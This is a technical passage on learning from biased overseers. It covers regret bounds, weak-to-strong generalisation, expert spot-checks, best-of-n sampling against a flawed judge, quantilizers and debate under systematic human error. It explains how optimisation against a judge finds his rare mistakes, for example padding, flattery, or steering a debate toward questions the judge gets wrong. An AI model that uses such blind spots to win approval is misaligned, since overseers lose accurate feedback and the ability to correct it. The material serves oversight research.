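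In an appendix, they allow the reward mapping to be wrong by up to δ for any action, which adds a term of 2δT to the regret bound. As in the proof above, HELiX chooses the action with the highest estimated reward, and the estimate may be δ too low for the best action and δ too high for the chosen one. Regret can also continue after the surviving hypotheses all agree on an action. With an exact mapping it would stop at that point, but with an approximate one the agreed action may still be up to 2δ worse than the best in every later round. The total added regret remains proportional to δT. Here δ corresponds to β, and a model replaces the help desk's overseer.

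Xu and colleagues state that if an imperfect verifier gives the true hypothesis an expected penalty up to Δ above the lowest, the regret bound gains a term linear in the number of rounds T, with a coefficient of order √Δ. They give no proof, but their general bound explains the square root. In that bound, regret grows with the square root of the tolerance multiplied by T, where the tolerance is the excess total penalty a hypothesis may collect before HELiX discards it. To avoid discarding the true hypothesis, the tolerance must leave room for an extra Δ per round, or ΔT in total, and √(ΔT × T) is √Δ × T. A verifier error of 0.01 can therefore add about 0.1 to the regret per round, before constants. Errors that average out over the feedback do not count towards Δ, so the verifier may be noisy as long as it is not systematically wrong.

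In a manual check of ten Battleship games, the true hypothesis stayed among the agent's candidates in about 96% of the steps. This mildly supports the unbiasedness assumption in that game. The game program's messages about hits and misses are always right, so the check mostly tests whether the language model reads them correctly. It is little evidence that the assumption would hold for a judge with mistaken views.

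In reinforcement learning, actions also affect which situations come next. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) considers a learner that plays T episodes of H steps each. After each step, the learner sees the outcome of its own action and some side observations, which are samples of what would have happened elsewhere. For example, a robot that moves up may be able to predict the result of moving up from nearby positions that its sensors cover. When all the observations are unbiased, regret is of order √(MH²T) plus a term that hardly grows with T, where M depends on how much the side observations overlap.

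The side observations may also be slightly wrong. If their errors are at most ε, the bound gains two terms, of order √(MH³Tε) and H²Tε, ignoring logarithmic factors. The second term is linear in T. It has a factor of H² because, at each of the H steps, a small error in the predicted next situation can misstate the value of the rest of the episode by up to about Hε. With ten steps and an error of 0.001, the linear term is about 0.1 per episode, out of a possible total reward of 10.

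This learner can avoid the linear term, however, because each side observation comes with a limit on its bias and the observations of the learner's own actions are unbiased. A learner that knows T can discard every side observation whose limit exceeds 1/√T, which is 0.01 for 10,000 episodes. The linear term then becomes H²√T, but M is larger because fewer observations remain. The help desk's learner cannot do this, because its overseer's reports come without a stated limit on their bias and it has no second, unbiased stream of observations.

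Noise alone would not have produced a linear term. *Online learning with noisy side observations* (Kocák, Neu and Valko, 2026; first presented in 2016) studies a simpler problem without episodes, in which a learner sees its own loss and noisy information about the losses of other actions. The quality of this information varies from one pair of actions to another. The paper's algorithm has regret of order √(α\*T), where α\* depends on how much the side observations reveal. Poorer information can raise α\*, but regret still grows as √T.

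The last of the three theorems concerns dueling bandits, in which the learner sees only a user's choices between two options. In *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024) assume that the user misperceives the difference in utility between the options by an amount that may vary from round to round. They prove that regret is at most the sum of two parts, which they call regret of decision and feedback error. Regret of decision is the ordinary regret from learning. Feedback error is the sum over rounds of the bias that the user's errors introduce into the learner's estimate of which direction is better, multiplied by the distance between the learner's choice and a point very close to the best one. It plays the same role as Σ [b(pₜ) − b(aₜ)], but in a setting where actions are points in space rather than items on a list.

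The regret bound for the RoSMID algorithm assumes that the error in round t is at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), where ρ lies between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.5 the error falls as 1/√t, and with ρ = 1 it need not fall. Over T rounds, the errors total at most order T^ρ. RoSMID is a form of gradient descent that learns more slowly when ρ is larger. Its regret is of order d × max(√T, T^ρ), where d is the number of dimensions of the options and logarithms are left out. No algorithm can improve on this order in the worst case. If ρ is 0.75, T^ρ is 1,000 after 10,000 rounds and about 31,600 after a million, so average regret per round falls from 0.10 to 0.03, ignoring constants. In simulations with ρ from 0.5 up to but not including 1, regret grew somewhat more slowly than T^ρ over 100,000 rounds. At ρ = 1 the bound is proportional to T, so it no longer guarantees that average regret approaches zero.

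### Errors that stop or fade

Suppose the largest possible bias varies over time, and call it βₜ in round t. The derivation goes through as before, with the sum of these limits in place of βT:

true regret ≤ judged regret + 2 Σ βₜ

The bias term per round approaches zero in the long run only if the average of the βₜ does. Suppose the overseer is off by up to 0.05 for his first 1,000 rounds, then reads the returns policy and makes no further mistakes. The βₜ sum to at most 50, so the bias term never exceeds 100, or 0.0001 per round after a million rounds. This is an example of the fixed corruption budget from the previous section.

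The errors need not stop altogether for average regret to go to zero. If βₜ is 0.5/√t, it is 0.05 in round 100 and 0.0005 in round one million. The sum is then about √T, so the bias term is about 2√T. After a million rounds this is 2,000, roughly as large as Hedge's own term with a thousand policies, and both terms go to zero when divided by T. Any bias that tends to zero has an average that also tends to zero, though the average falls slowly if the bias does. A bias that falls from 0.12 to 0.05 and stays there still leaves up to 0.10 of true regret per round.

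A consistent judge meets neither condition. His errors recur in every round, so they can add up to βT, which corresponds to ρ = 1 in the notation of Cheng and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues assume fading errors because behavioural studies suggest that people refine their preferences as they use a system. This seems reasonable for someone who is learning what she likes by experiencing the results of her choices. But the help desk's overseer never hears from the customer whose return the shop refused, so grading another hundred thousand answers teaches him nothing about the returns policy. When the overseer is a model whose parameters do not change, its errors cannot fade.

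When the total size of the user's errors is unknown, a lower learning rate makes RoSMID more robust, but Cheng and colleagues find that no rate in the range they consider gives a sublinear regret bound once the errors add up to the order of T. At the highest rate, the bound stays sublinear as long as the errors total less than about T^(3/4). Lower rates tolerate larger totals, but the bound then grows faster than √T even when the user makes no errors.

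With a consistent overseer, the bias term per round can grow during training. At the start of the help-desk run, Hedge follows each policy half the time, and the average difference in bias between the plain policy and Hedge's choice is 0.085. By the end, the difference is close to 0.17, because Hedge has moved to the policy that the overseer overrates.

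## Why the judge's feedback alone cannot remove the term, and what can

The 2βT term comes from a calculation about learners with low judged regret. But no algorithm, however clever, can guarantee avoiding more than a small part of it using only the overseer's reports. The proof shows what kind of extra information would help.

### Indistinguishable worlds

Suppose customers keep asking the help desk whether they can return an opened product, and the desk has K stock replies. The overseer does not know the returns policy and finds all the replies equally good, so each has a judged loss of 1/2. One reply has a true loss of 1/2 − β, and the others have 1/2 + β. There are K possible worlds, one for each reply that might be the good one. In each world the overseer is off by exactly β on every reply, so he satisfies the condition for the 2βT bound.

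He sends the same reports in all K worlds. The learner may choose at random, see every reply's score or have unlimited computing power, but its choices depend only on the reports and its own random draws, so on average it behaves the same way in every world. Let nᵢ be the expected number of rounds in which it uses reply i. These numbers add up to T. In the world where reply i is the good one, every use of another reply costs 2β, so

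true regret in world i = 2β(T − nᵢ)

and the average over the K worlds is

2β(T − T/K) = 2β(1 − 1/K)T

In at least one world, the learner's true regret is at least as high as the average over all the worlds. With ten replies, β = 0.05 and 10,000 rounds, this means a true regret of at least 900 in some world, while the upper bound is 1,000. With a thousand replies, the lower bound rises to 999. The judged regret is zero in every world. Noise in the reports does not change these results, provided that its distribution does not depend on which reply is truly good. A learner that picks replies uniformly at random has a regret of exactly 2β(1 − 1/K)T in each world, so no learner can have a lower worst-case regret than random choice.

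With only two replies, the argument gives half of 2βT, but a learner that keeps its judged regret low can have much higher true regret. Suppose the good reply has a judged loss of 0.51 and a true loss of 0.46, and the bad one has a judged loss of 0.50 and a true loss of 0.55, so the overseer is off by 0.05 on both. Over a million rounds, Hedge's judged regret is at most about 589. Each use of the good reply adds 0.01 to it, so Hedge can use the good reply in at most about 58,900 rounds. Its true regret is therefore at least 84,700, against a bound of 100,000 for the bias term. Choosing between the replies by coin toss would give an expected true regret of 45,000.

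The √T part of the bound is unavoidable even with a perfect overseer. Worst-case regret is therefore at least the larger of the two parts, so the bound from the previous section is tight to within a factor of about two.

"Irreducible" here means irreducible given only this judge's feedback. One complaint from a customer whose return the shop refused would rule out some of the worlds. Prior knowledge would also help. If the learner has good reason to think that a particular reply is right with probability p, it can always use that reply, and its expected regret is 2β(1 − p)T. A language model that has read thousands of returns policies might well start with p = 0.9. But training on the overseer's reports does not reward it for using this knowledge, and if he slightly prefers another reply, training moves the model toward that reply despite what it knows.

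### When the learner's model is wrong

A similar term arises in misspecified linear bandits, but there the rewards are true and the learner's linear model is wrong by up to ε. This term can exceed 2ε per round because ε is multiplied by a factor that can grow with the square root of d, the number of features.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, prove that a learner with K actions can achieve

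regret ≤ C × [√(dT ln(KT)) + ε√d × T ln T]

where C is a constant. Their algorithm measures a few well-chosen actions, fits the weights and predicts the rest. Each prediction is a combination of the measured rewards, and even with the best choice of what to measure, the coefficients in that combination can add up to about √(2d) in size. Errors of ε in the measured rewards can therefore add up to ε√(2d) in a prediction. With 100 features, about 630 noiseless measurements are enough to predict every action's reward to within 15ε, whether there are a thousand actions or a billion. The action that looks best is then at most about 30ε worse than the one that is best.

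In ordinary supervised learning, a model's average squared error on new cases settles at the order of ε², with no factor of d, because the new cases come from the same mixture as the training cases. A bandit learner instead seeks the action with the highest prediction, and that prediction is often too high.

The same paper shows that no algorithm can avoid the √d in general. For some set of features, every learner faces a problem in which

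regret ≥ ε × min(T, (K − 1)/2) × √((d − 1) / (8 ln K))

The construction gives one of K actions a reward of ε × √((d − 1)/(8 ln K)) and the others a reward of zero. With enough dimensions, the actions can have feature vectors that are all nearly at right angles to each other. A weighted sum of the features can then match every reward to within ε, so the features give little information about which action is the good one, and the learner must try about half the actions on average to find it. With a million actions and 10,001 features, the good action's reward is about 9.5ε. A learner may need a number of trials that grows exponentially with d to get its error close to ε. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) describes the same trade-off in reinforcement learning, where exponentially many trials achieve an error of order ε and polynomially many achieve ε√d.

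The needle resembles the good reply at the help desk, but a learner that tries the needle sees its reward and can stop searching. That is why the lower bound contains min(T, (K − 1)/2) and no longer grows once there are more rounds than actions. A learner at the help desk that picks at random among ten replies uses the good one every tenth round on average, but each time it sees only a score of 1/2, not its reward.

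*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) introduced the algorithm mentioned earlier, which drops the linear model when a test for linearity fails. It samples d + 1 actions and checks whether a linear formula fits their rewards. If not, it falls back on UCB, which ignores the features and has regret of order √(KT) up to logarithms. The test works only when departures from linearity are widespread, and the paper proves that this limit is unavoidable. Any algorithm with the best possible regret on truly linear problems has regret linear in T on some problem where a single action departs from the formula. Such an algorithm keeps its regret low by trying most poor actions only a handful of times, so if the reward of one of them were raised until it was the best action, the algorithm would probably never detect the change. Another sample of that action would have given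 some information about the change, though, which is not so when the judge is biased.

The two problems are easy to confuse because one equation describes the data in both:

report = weighted sum of features + deviation + noise

In a misspecified bandit, the deviation from the weighted sum is part of the action's true value, so it counts toward regret. With a biased overseer, the deviation is the overseer's error and is left out of regret. If the weighted sum is 0.6 and the deviation is 0.1, the action is worth 0.7 in the first problem and 0.6 in the second. The reports are the same in both, so the learner cannot tell from them which problem it has.

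Treating bias as misspecification is harmless when the bias shrinks fast enough as the number of rounds T grows. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli, 2026) does this for a learner whose set of available actions in each round depends on the set before. The paper replaces the changing sets with a single averaged one, which biases the rewards. Its method delays the feedback until the process depends little on its earlier state. This keeps the bias in each round below a constant divided by T, so the total over all T rounds stays below that constant. The bias of an overseer who never learns the returns policy does not shrink with T.

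The problems can also compound. Suppose the true rewards follow the linear formula exactly but the overseer's errors follow no linear pattern. The learner sees only the judged rewards, so it faces a misspecified linear problem with ε = β. When measured rewards can be off by up to β, Lattimore and colleagues bound the prediction error by ε + (ε + β)√(2d). A linear learner's judged regret may therefore contain a term of order β√d × T, on top of the 2βT between judged and true regret. Hedge, which uses no linear model, has only the 2βT term.

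### Biases of known form

Assuming the bias has a particular form rules out most of the K worlds and can make the rest distinguishable. In the group-bias problem that Gaucher and colleagues study, the overseer adds a fixed amount ω to the evaluation of every action in one group and subtracts ω from the evaluation of every action in the other, so the only thing the learner doesn't know about the bias is the value of ω.

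Suppose that true value is a linear function of an answer's completeness alone, and that the overseer marks up flattering answers. Two plain answers with completeness 0.2 and 0.6 receive average evaluations of 0.3 and 0.5, so a plain answer with completeness 0.4 should receive 0.4. If a flattering answer with the same completeness receives 0.6, flattery adds 0.2 to the evaluation. This makes ω = 0.1, and the learner can correct for the preference everywhere.

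This can be expensive, because the answers that best reveal the bias may be poor ones. An ordinary bandit learner soon stops taking actions that look bad, and would then have nothing left from which to estimate ω. Gaucher and colleagues' algorithm ranks actions within each group, where the bias cancels, and sets rounds aside for measuring ω. Let κ be the least regret that buys an estimate of ω with variance 1. Spending nκ reduces the typical error to about 1/√n, and a learner that then relies on the estimate may lose about that much in every remaining round:

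total regret ≈ nκ + T/√n

The two parts balance when n is about (T/κ)^(2/3), and the total is then of order κ^(1/3) × T^(2/3). With κ = 1 and a million rounds, the learner loses about 10,000 to measurement and about another 10,000 to the remaining error. Their algorithm stops measuring at about this point even if it has not identified which group contains the best action. If one group clearly contains all the good actions, the correction adds little to the usual loss from learning.

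The assumption is mostly about the truth. Group membership must not itself be a weighted sum of the features. Suppose the learner allows that length might be a real merit, and every padded answer is long in proportion to its padding. The overseer's reports would then be the same whether customers value length or the overseer merely likes padding, so the designers have to rule out one of these explanations themselves.

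Faw and colleagues state that sublinear regret is impossible without some assumption about how the feedback relates to real value. In their hiring-committee model, choosing the remaining groups equally often makes the bias nearly cancel, so the learner never has to return to clearly bad options to measure it. Worst-case regret therefore still grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. In the simplest version of the model, the bias multiplies the regret bound by roughly 15 times the number of groups, or 30 for two groups, before other constants.

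Even if the learner knew exactly how the committee distorts each group's value, rescaling the ratings to undo the distortion would be a poor correction because it also amplifies the noise. If a group makes up 1% of the committee, its ratings appear at a hundredth of their real size, and multiplying them by 100 would also multiply the noise by 100. In simulations by Faw and colleagues, a standard algorithm had much larger regret with ratings corrected this way than with the real rewards.

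An imperfect formula for the bias can still be useful. If the corrected scores are still off by up to β′, the earlier derivation applies with β′ in place of β, and the floor falls from 2β to at most 2β′. However, β′ can't be determined from the reports alone. If an overseer favours both flattery and confident wording, and the two usually occur together, a model of flattery alone can fit the reports quite well. The learner will then reward confident answers that don't flatter.

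### Biases that the student cannot represent

Most systems learn from an overseer through a model that predicts his scores, and a model that cannot represent his mistakes may fail to learn them. Researchers study this as weak-to-strong generalisation, training a strong model (the student) on a weaker supervisor's labels in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) gives the cleanest result. Let ℓ be the true losses of all answers, j the overseer's judged losses, and f the student's predictions. Let ‖u − v‖² be the average squared difference between two such sets of numbers, over a stated mixture of questions and answers. The student can produce any set of predictions in a collection V, and training picks the one closest to j. The theorem assumes that V contains ℓ and is convex, meaning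 that any blend of two sets of predictions in V is also in V.

The proof takes a few lines. Start at f and move a small fraction λ of the way towards ℓ. By convexity the new point is still in V, and since f is the closest point to j, the new point can't be closer:

‖f − j + λ(ℓ − f)‖² ≥ ‖f − j‖²

Write ⟨u, v⟩ for the average product of two sets of numbers. Expanding the left side, cancelling ‖f − j‖² and dividing by λ leaves

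2⟨f − j, ℓ − f⟩ + λ‖ℓ − f‖² ≥ 0

This holds for every λ between 0 and 1, however small, so ⟨f − j, ℓ − f⟩ cannot be negative. Now split the overseer's error into two steps, ℓ − j = (ℓ − f) + (f − j), and expand its square:

‖ℓ − j‖² = ‖ℓ − f‖² + ‖f − j‖² + 2⟨f − j, ℓ − f⟩ ≥ ‖ℓ − f‖² + ‖f − j‖²

Rearranged, this is the misfit inequality:

student's error ≤ overseer's error − misfit

where the misfit, ‖f − j‖², is the student's remaining disagreement with the overseer after training. Anyone can measure the misfit without knowing the truth.

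In the earlier example, the plain and padded answers have true losses of 0.20 and 0.30 and judged losses of 0.25 and 0.18. Suppose that half of all answers are of each kind, and that the designers build into the student the rule that padding never improves an answer. The student can then predict only losses that are at least as high for padded answers as for plain ones. These predictions form a convex set that contains the true losses, and the point in it closest to the overseer's scores is 0.215 for both kinds. The overseer's mean squared error is 0.00845 and the misfit between student and overseer is 0.00123, so by the theorem the student's error is at most 0.00722. Its actual error is 0.00373. The student no longer favors padded answers, but it scores both kinds equally, so a learner that chooses between them at random with equal probability has an expected regret of 0.05 per round instead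 of 0.10.

When V consists of all weighted sums of some features, the inequality becomes an equality, and the student inherits exactly the part of the bias that a weighted sum of its features can reproduce. If the overseer gives lower marks after lunch and the student doesn't know the time of day, it learns at most a constant offset. If the overseer likes flattery and the student can recognise flattery, it learns to flatter. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) uses this to choose overseers, since the student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. An overseer with large errors that the student cannot represent may therefore be better than a more accurate one whose errors it can.

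This remedy becomes weaker as models improve. A student that can represent everything the overseer can fits his scores perfectly, so its misfit is zero and the theorem guarantees only that it is no worse than he is. A model that writes well enough to be useful can also recognise padding and flattery, so it will learn the overseer's bias towards them.

The inequality also concerns average prediction error, which can fall without improving decisions. In the example with K replies, let V be the set of all blends of the K possible tables of true losses. V is convex and contains the truth in every world. When the overseer scores every reply 1/2, the student's best fit in V also gives every reply the same score, 1/2 + β − 2β/K. The student's mean squared error is 0.36β² with ten replies and 0.004β² with a thousand, compared with β² for the overseer. The student correctly rates most replies as worse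 than the overseer does, but it gives the good reply the same score as the others, so the true regret is unchanged.

The theorem does not directly cover neural networks, because they do not form a convex collection. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to a wide family of error measures, including the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train classifiers. For non-convex classes, they consider blends of k strong models and obtain a similar inequality with an extra error that vanishes as k grows, though developers usually train one model rather than a blend.

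*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a theoretical study of high-dimensional linear regression, finds that the student copies the teacher's error in the directions it learns and suppresses the teacher's random scatter in the directions it barely learns. What the teacher is structurally unable to express also limits the student, even where the student could have represented it. In this report's terms, the student mostly removes noise, but it inherits a consistent bias towards a feature that it learns early.

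Two other papers give conditions under which the student beats its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a student without the advantages assumed in earlier results, such as greater capacity, a penalty on complicated solutions or early stopping. Whether that student beats its teacher depends on quantities such as the amount of data and the size of the student. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) studies networks whose first layer stays random. In favourable cases the student's error is about the square of the teacher's, so an error of 0.01 becomes about 0.0001. In some regimes the student improves on the teacher if and only if the part of the target beyond a certain complexity is negligible compared with the teacher's error.

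The evidence for trained language models is thinner. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) trained weak Llama models on human preferences between pairs of responses, used these models to relabel a second batch of pairs, and trained stronger models on those labels. At each stage, they compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate the preferred responses, with reinforcement learning against a reward model, which is called RLHF when the preferences come from humans and RLAIF when they come from a model.

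The measure of failure, called blind-spot deception, is the share of the strong model's errors in which it was confidently wrong while the weak model was unsure. A model's confidence is how strongly it favours the response that humans preferred, on a scale from 0 to 1. An error counted if the strong model's confidence was below 0.25 and the weak model's was between 0.25 and 0.75. Despite its name, the measure does not show intent to deceive.

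| Weak model → strong model | PKU-SafeRLHF dataset | HH-RLHF dataset |
|---|---|---|
| SFT → SFT | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SFT → RLAIF | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| RLHF → SFT | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| RLHF → RLAIF | 45.7% | 7.3% |

In the worst case, nearly half of the strong model's mistakes were confident mistakes on pairs where its supervisor was not confident. The strong model did not copy these mistakes from a confident supervisor, so a departure from the supervisor can be a new error rather than a correction. This share tended to be higher when the strong model's scores varied more, with a rank correlation of 0.93 over the eight settings and 0.89 without the most extreme one. Osooli and colleagues call this exploratory because they have only eight settings, one family of models and datasets about harmlessness.

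The experiment doesn't test the misfit inequality itself. They compute an upper limit on the student's error that makes no assumption of convexity:

student's error ≤ (√(weak model's error) + √misfit)²

This general bound on the student's error rises with misfit, whereas the convex theorem's bound falls. If the weak model's error is 0.04 and the misfit is 0.01, the student's error is at most 0.03 under the convex theorem but can be as high as 0.09 under the general bound. Someone who sees a student disagree with its overseer therefore needs to know that the student can represent the truth before treating the disagreement as a good sign.

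### Trusted checks

The most direct remedy is to get correct grades for some of the answers. Suppose a careful expert, who knows the returns policy and can look up what happened to the customer, grades a small sample of the answers the overseer has already scored. Having her grade every answer would cost too much. The difference between her grades and the overseer's is an estimate of his bias.

Suppose the expert checks m answers from each of K policies. Let σ be the typical spread of the difference between her grade and the overseer's score on a single answer. The average of the m differences estimates the overseer's average bias on that policy with a typical error of σ/√m. The learner subtracts this estimate from the overseer's scores for that policy and trains on the result. If the mixture of situations does not change, the corrected scores have a bias of about σ/√m instead of β, and the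 bias term becomes about 2σT/√m. A guarantee that holds with high probability needs an extra logarithmic factor.

If each check costs c, on the same scale as the losses, then

cost of checking + cost of remaining error ≈ cKm + 2σT/√m

The total is smallest when m = (σT/(cK))^(2/3), and it is then 3 × (cK)^(1/3) × (σT)^(2/3). Gaucher and colleagues found the same T^(2/3) rate, because in both cases each measurement adds to the regret once, while the remaining error adds to it in every round.

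Suppose there are two policies, σ = 0.15, a million rounds, and each check adds as much loss as one worst possible answer. The best plan is then to make about 1,780 checks per policy. The checks add a loss of about 3,560 and the remaining error adds at most about 7,110, for a total of at most about 0.011 per round. Without checks, the help desk loses 0.10 per round because of its overseer. Over ten million rounds, with the best number of checks for that length, the average loss falls to about 0.005. If the designers instead make a fixed number of checks, m per policy, and then stop, a loss of up to 2σ/√m per round remains however many rounds follow.

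Far fewer checks are often enough. The padded policy is 0.10 worse than the plain one. With 18 checks of each, the typical error in the estimated difference is 0.15 × √(2/18) = 0.05, so the learner ranks them correctly about 98% of the time, and the floor disappears once the ranking is right. A gap of 0.01 would need 1,800 checks of each policy for the same confidence, but ranking them wrongly would add only 0.01 regret per round.

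The overseer is still useful under this scheme, because the number of checks depends on σ, the spread of his grades around the expert's, which is small if he usually agrees with her. If the learner used the expert's grades alone, the number of checks would depend on the spread of the true losses instead. If that spread is 0.4, the learner would need about seven times as many checks.

The designers can also spread the checks over the whole run. In each round, with probability p, the expert scores the answers too. When she does, the learner uses the overseer's score plus (expert's grade − overseer's score)/p. Otherwise it uses the overseer's score. On average this equals her grade, so the linear term vanishes with no need to estimate the bias. Dividing by p increases the variance of the losses, and the regret grows roughly as σ√(T ln N / p). Choosing p to balance this against the checking cost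 cpT gives T^(2/3) again. Arbital's scheme, in which Hugh very carefully grades a random sample of answers, is similar but does not use a cheaper judge for the rest.

This becomes harder when there are many possible answers. In the worlds with K replies, a perfect expert who checks them in random order finds the good one after about K/2 checks, or about five for ten replies and half a million for a million. Language allows endlessly many answers, so the corrections have to generalise from the checked answers to the rest. The theorem by Lattimore and colleagues bounds the error of this generalisation if we apply it to the overseer's bias instead of to the reward. Suppose his bias is, to within 0.005, a weighted sum of ten known features, such as length and flattery. About 50 well-chosen, noise-free checks determine his bias on every answer to within 0.005 × (1 + √20), or about 0.027. The guaranteed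 floor is 0.055 per round, compared with 0.24 for an uncorrected overseer with β = 0.12. The factor of √d appears again, but it now multiplies the error in the description of the bias instead of the bias itself.

The expert must also check some answers that the learner would not have given, chosen by someone other than the learner. Checking only the learner's own answers does reveal the overseer's leniency. In the running example, it shows that padded answers have a true loss of 0.30, which is worse than the plain policy's uncorrected 0.25, so the learner switches to plain answers. But if the overseer had been harsher on plain answers and given them a judged loss of 0.35, the learner would have kept padding, and no number of checks on its own answers would have shown that the plain ones were better.

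The expert can be biased too. If her bias is up to β₀, the correction replaces the floor of 2β with one of up to 2β₀. If she shares the overseer's misconception about the returns policy, her grades will agree with his and the checks won't reveal the error. Debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge, is one attempt to make careful judgments take less effort, and some versions can tolerate a certain amount of judge error. With any method, errors in the trusted answers limit how well the learner can do.

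## How often the judge is wrong, and on which questions

The bound of 2βT requires the overseer's bias to be at most β on every answer the learner might give. Checking a sample cannot confirm this. An expert might regrade 300 of the overseer's scores and find them all within 0.05 of her own, yet the overseer could still be off by 0.9 on one of the million answers she did not see. A learner that searches for answers with low judged loss may well find that one.

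A sample does support a claim about frequency. She found no bad errors in 300 sampled answers, so she can be fairly confident that the overseer's rate of bad errors, ε, is below 1%. If the rate were higher, she would have had less than a 5% chance of finding none. His rare errors may still be very large. But the 1% applies to the mix of answers she sampled, and training a learner on his scores changes that mix.

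### Choosing the best-rated answer

Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to optimise against a judge. A model writes n answers to the same question, and the system sends the one the judge rates highest. Suppose the judge wrongly gives top marks to 1% of the model's answers, and no other answer scores as high. A single random answer then has a 1% chance of being one of these mistakes. The highest-rated of n answers is a mistake whenever at least one of the n is, which has probability 1 − 0.99^n.

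| Answers written, n | Chance that the chosen answer is a mistake | n × 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 100% |
| 500 | over 99% | no limit |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, but at n = 500 almost every answer the system sends is one he misjudged. This calculation assumes that his mistakes score higher than all other answers. If another 10% of the answers deserve top marks and the system breaks ties for first place at random, the share of mistakes among the answers it sends stays near 1/11, or 9%, however large n becomes.

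The last column shows a limit that holds more generally. Call the mixture on which someone measured ε the reference. If a policy makes no answer more than C times as likely as the reference does, it gives the wrongly judged answers at most C times their total probability under the reference:

policy's error rate ≤ C × ε

Best-of-n returns one of the n answers it samples, so it makes no answer more than n times as likely, and C is at most n. This bound is close to the true value for small n and useless once n reaches 1/ε.

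We can put this into the additive bound in place of β. Suppose that judged loss equals true loss except on an ε-fraction of answers under the reference, where the bias may be as large as 1. If the learner and the comparator both stay within the factor C, each of them gives a wrongly judged answer in at most a fraction Cε of the rounds on average, so

expected true regret ≤ expected judged regret + 2CεT

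With ε = 0.1% and C = 10, the last term is 0.02 per round, the same as for β = 0.01. The comparator must now also stay close to the reference, so the bound does not compare the learner with a better policy whose answers the reference rarely gives. Hedge does not enforce any fixed C. If the reference is an equal mixture of N policies, Hedge can raise one policy's probability from 1/N to nearly 1. With a thousand policies, C can be almost a thousand, and the bound then guarantees nothing at an error rate of 0.1%.

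Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), has a built-in limit on C. A quantilizer ranks the reference's actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, so no action is more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference. With q = 10% and ε = 1%, at most 10% of its choices are mistakes. Taylor showed that no policy with the same limit on C achieves a higher score. The quantilizer doesn't favor the very best actions within the top fraction, because their scores don't distinguish them from the judge's worst mistakes.

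Developers more often limit the KL divergence from the reference, which is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer is under the policy than under the reference. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an upper bound of log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n. At n = 100 the bound is 3.6 in natural logarithms, or about 0.007 per word in a 500-word answer. In the example, 63% of the policy's answers are mistakes even though the divergence per word is this small.

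Theorems about best-of-n often assume that the judge's error is small on average. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that an earlier proof of its optimality requires the reward model, which stands in for the judge, to be close to the true reward in average squared error over the base model's answers. A reward model can meet this requirement and still have a large error on a rare answer. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) gives an example with such an answer, whose probability is about 3/n. An error of size e on that answer adds only about 3e²/n to the average squared error, but the answer appears among n samples more than 95% of the time. The resulting lower bound on regret is about 0.17 × √n × the reward model's root-mean-square error. If that error is 0.01, regret can be at least 0.017 for n = 100 and 0.17 for n = 10,000.

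These are worst cases, and *From Curiosity to Caution* argues that real reward models need not err in the worst possible way. That may well be right for the reward models in use today, but it is hard to rely on, because the average error is the same whether the mistakes are in harmless places or in places the optimiser will reach.

### Letting the opponent rewrite the judge's answers

The errors so far have been in scoring answers. In debate, the human judge also answers questions, and those answers can be wrong in the same way. Theorists treat debate as a shortcut through a computation too large to run in full, in which a hard question is split into smaller and smaller pieces and a human answers the final ones. Two models argue over which piece contains the flaw, so the human needs to look at only a few.

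If the human is systematically wrong about some of the pieces, even running the whole computation would not give a safe answer, so a shortcut to its result doesn't help. Geoffrey Irving addresses this problem in his 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumes that the human is wrong on at most an ε-fraction of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which questions these are. He leaves errors in known places to other methods.

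Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Irving adds a rule that lets Bob choose a classifier that flags at most an ε-fraction of the questions under μ. Whenever the debate puts a flagged question to the human, Bob may replace the human's answer with any answer he likes.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, then at equilibrium, where neither gains by changing strategy, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives errors on an ε-fraction of questions. A false statement loses because Bob can flag exactly the questions that the human gets wrong and fill in the right answers, so the debate runs as it would before a human who never errs. If the statement is true, Bob will use his allowance of flags to damage Alice's argument, so she needs one that he cannot break. The protocol therefore protects against false claims but rejects some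 true ones.

For example, let ε be 1% and suppose that a statement is true if most of 1,000 equally likely questions have the answer yes. If μ covers only these questions, Bob can rewrite ten answers, so Alice wins if at least 511 are yes. If 505 are yes, the statement is true but she loses. If μ instead covers a million equally likely questions, including these, Bob can rewrite 10,000 answers. That is enough to change all thousand that matter, so Alice loses even if they are all yes.

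### Natural and induced questions

The choice of μ therefore matters a great deal. Irving considers both the natural distribution, which contains the questions people normally receive, and the induced distribution, which contains the questions that reach the human after the debaters have been trained to play well. He warns that the two may be very different, and that the debaters could concentrate on strange questions, nearly all of which fall within the small fraction the human gets wrong.

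Suppose the help desk's overseer is wrong only about opened products, which make up 1% of ordinary questions. A debater who benefits from the overseer's mistake will steer the argument towards opened products. If half the questions that reach the overseer are about opened products, he is wrong half the time, although his error rate on ordinary questions is still 1%. In terms of the earlier limit, the debaters have made these questions 50 times as common, and the rules of debate don't limit C.

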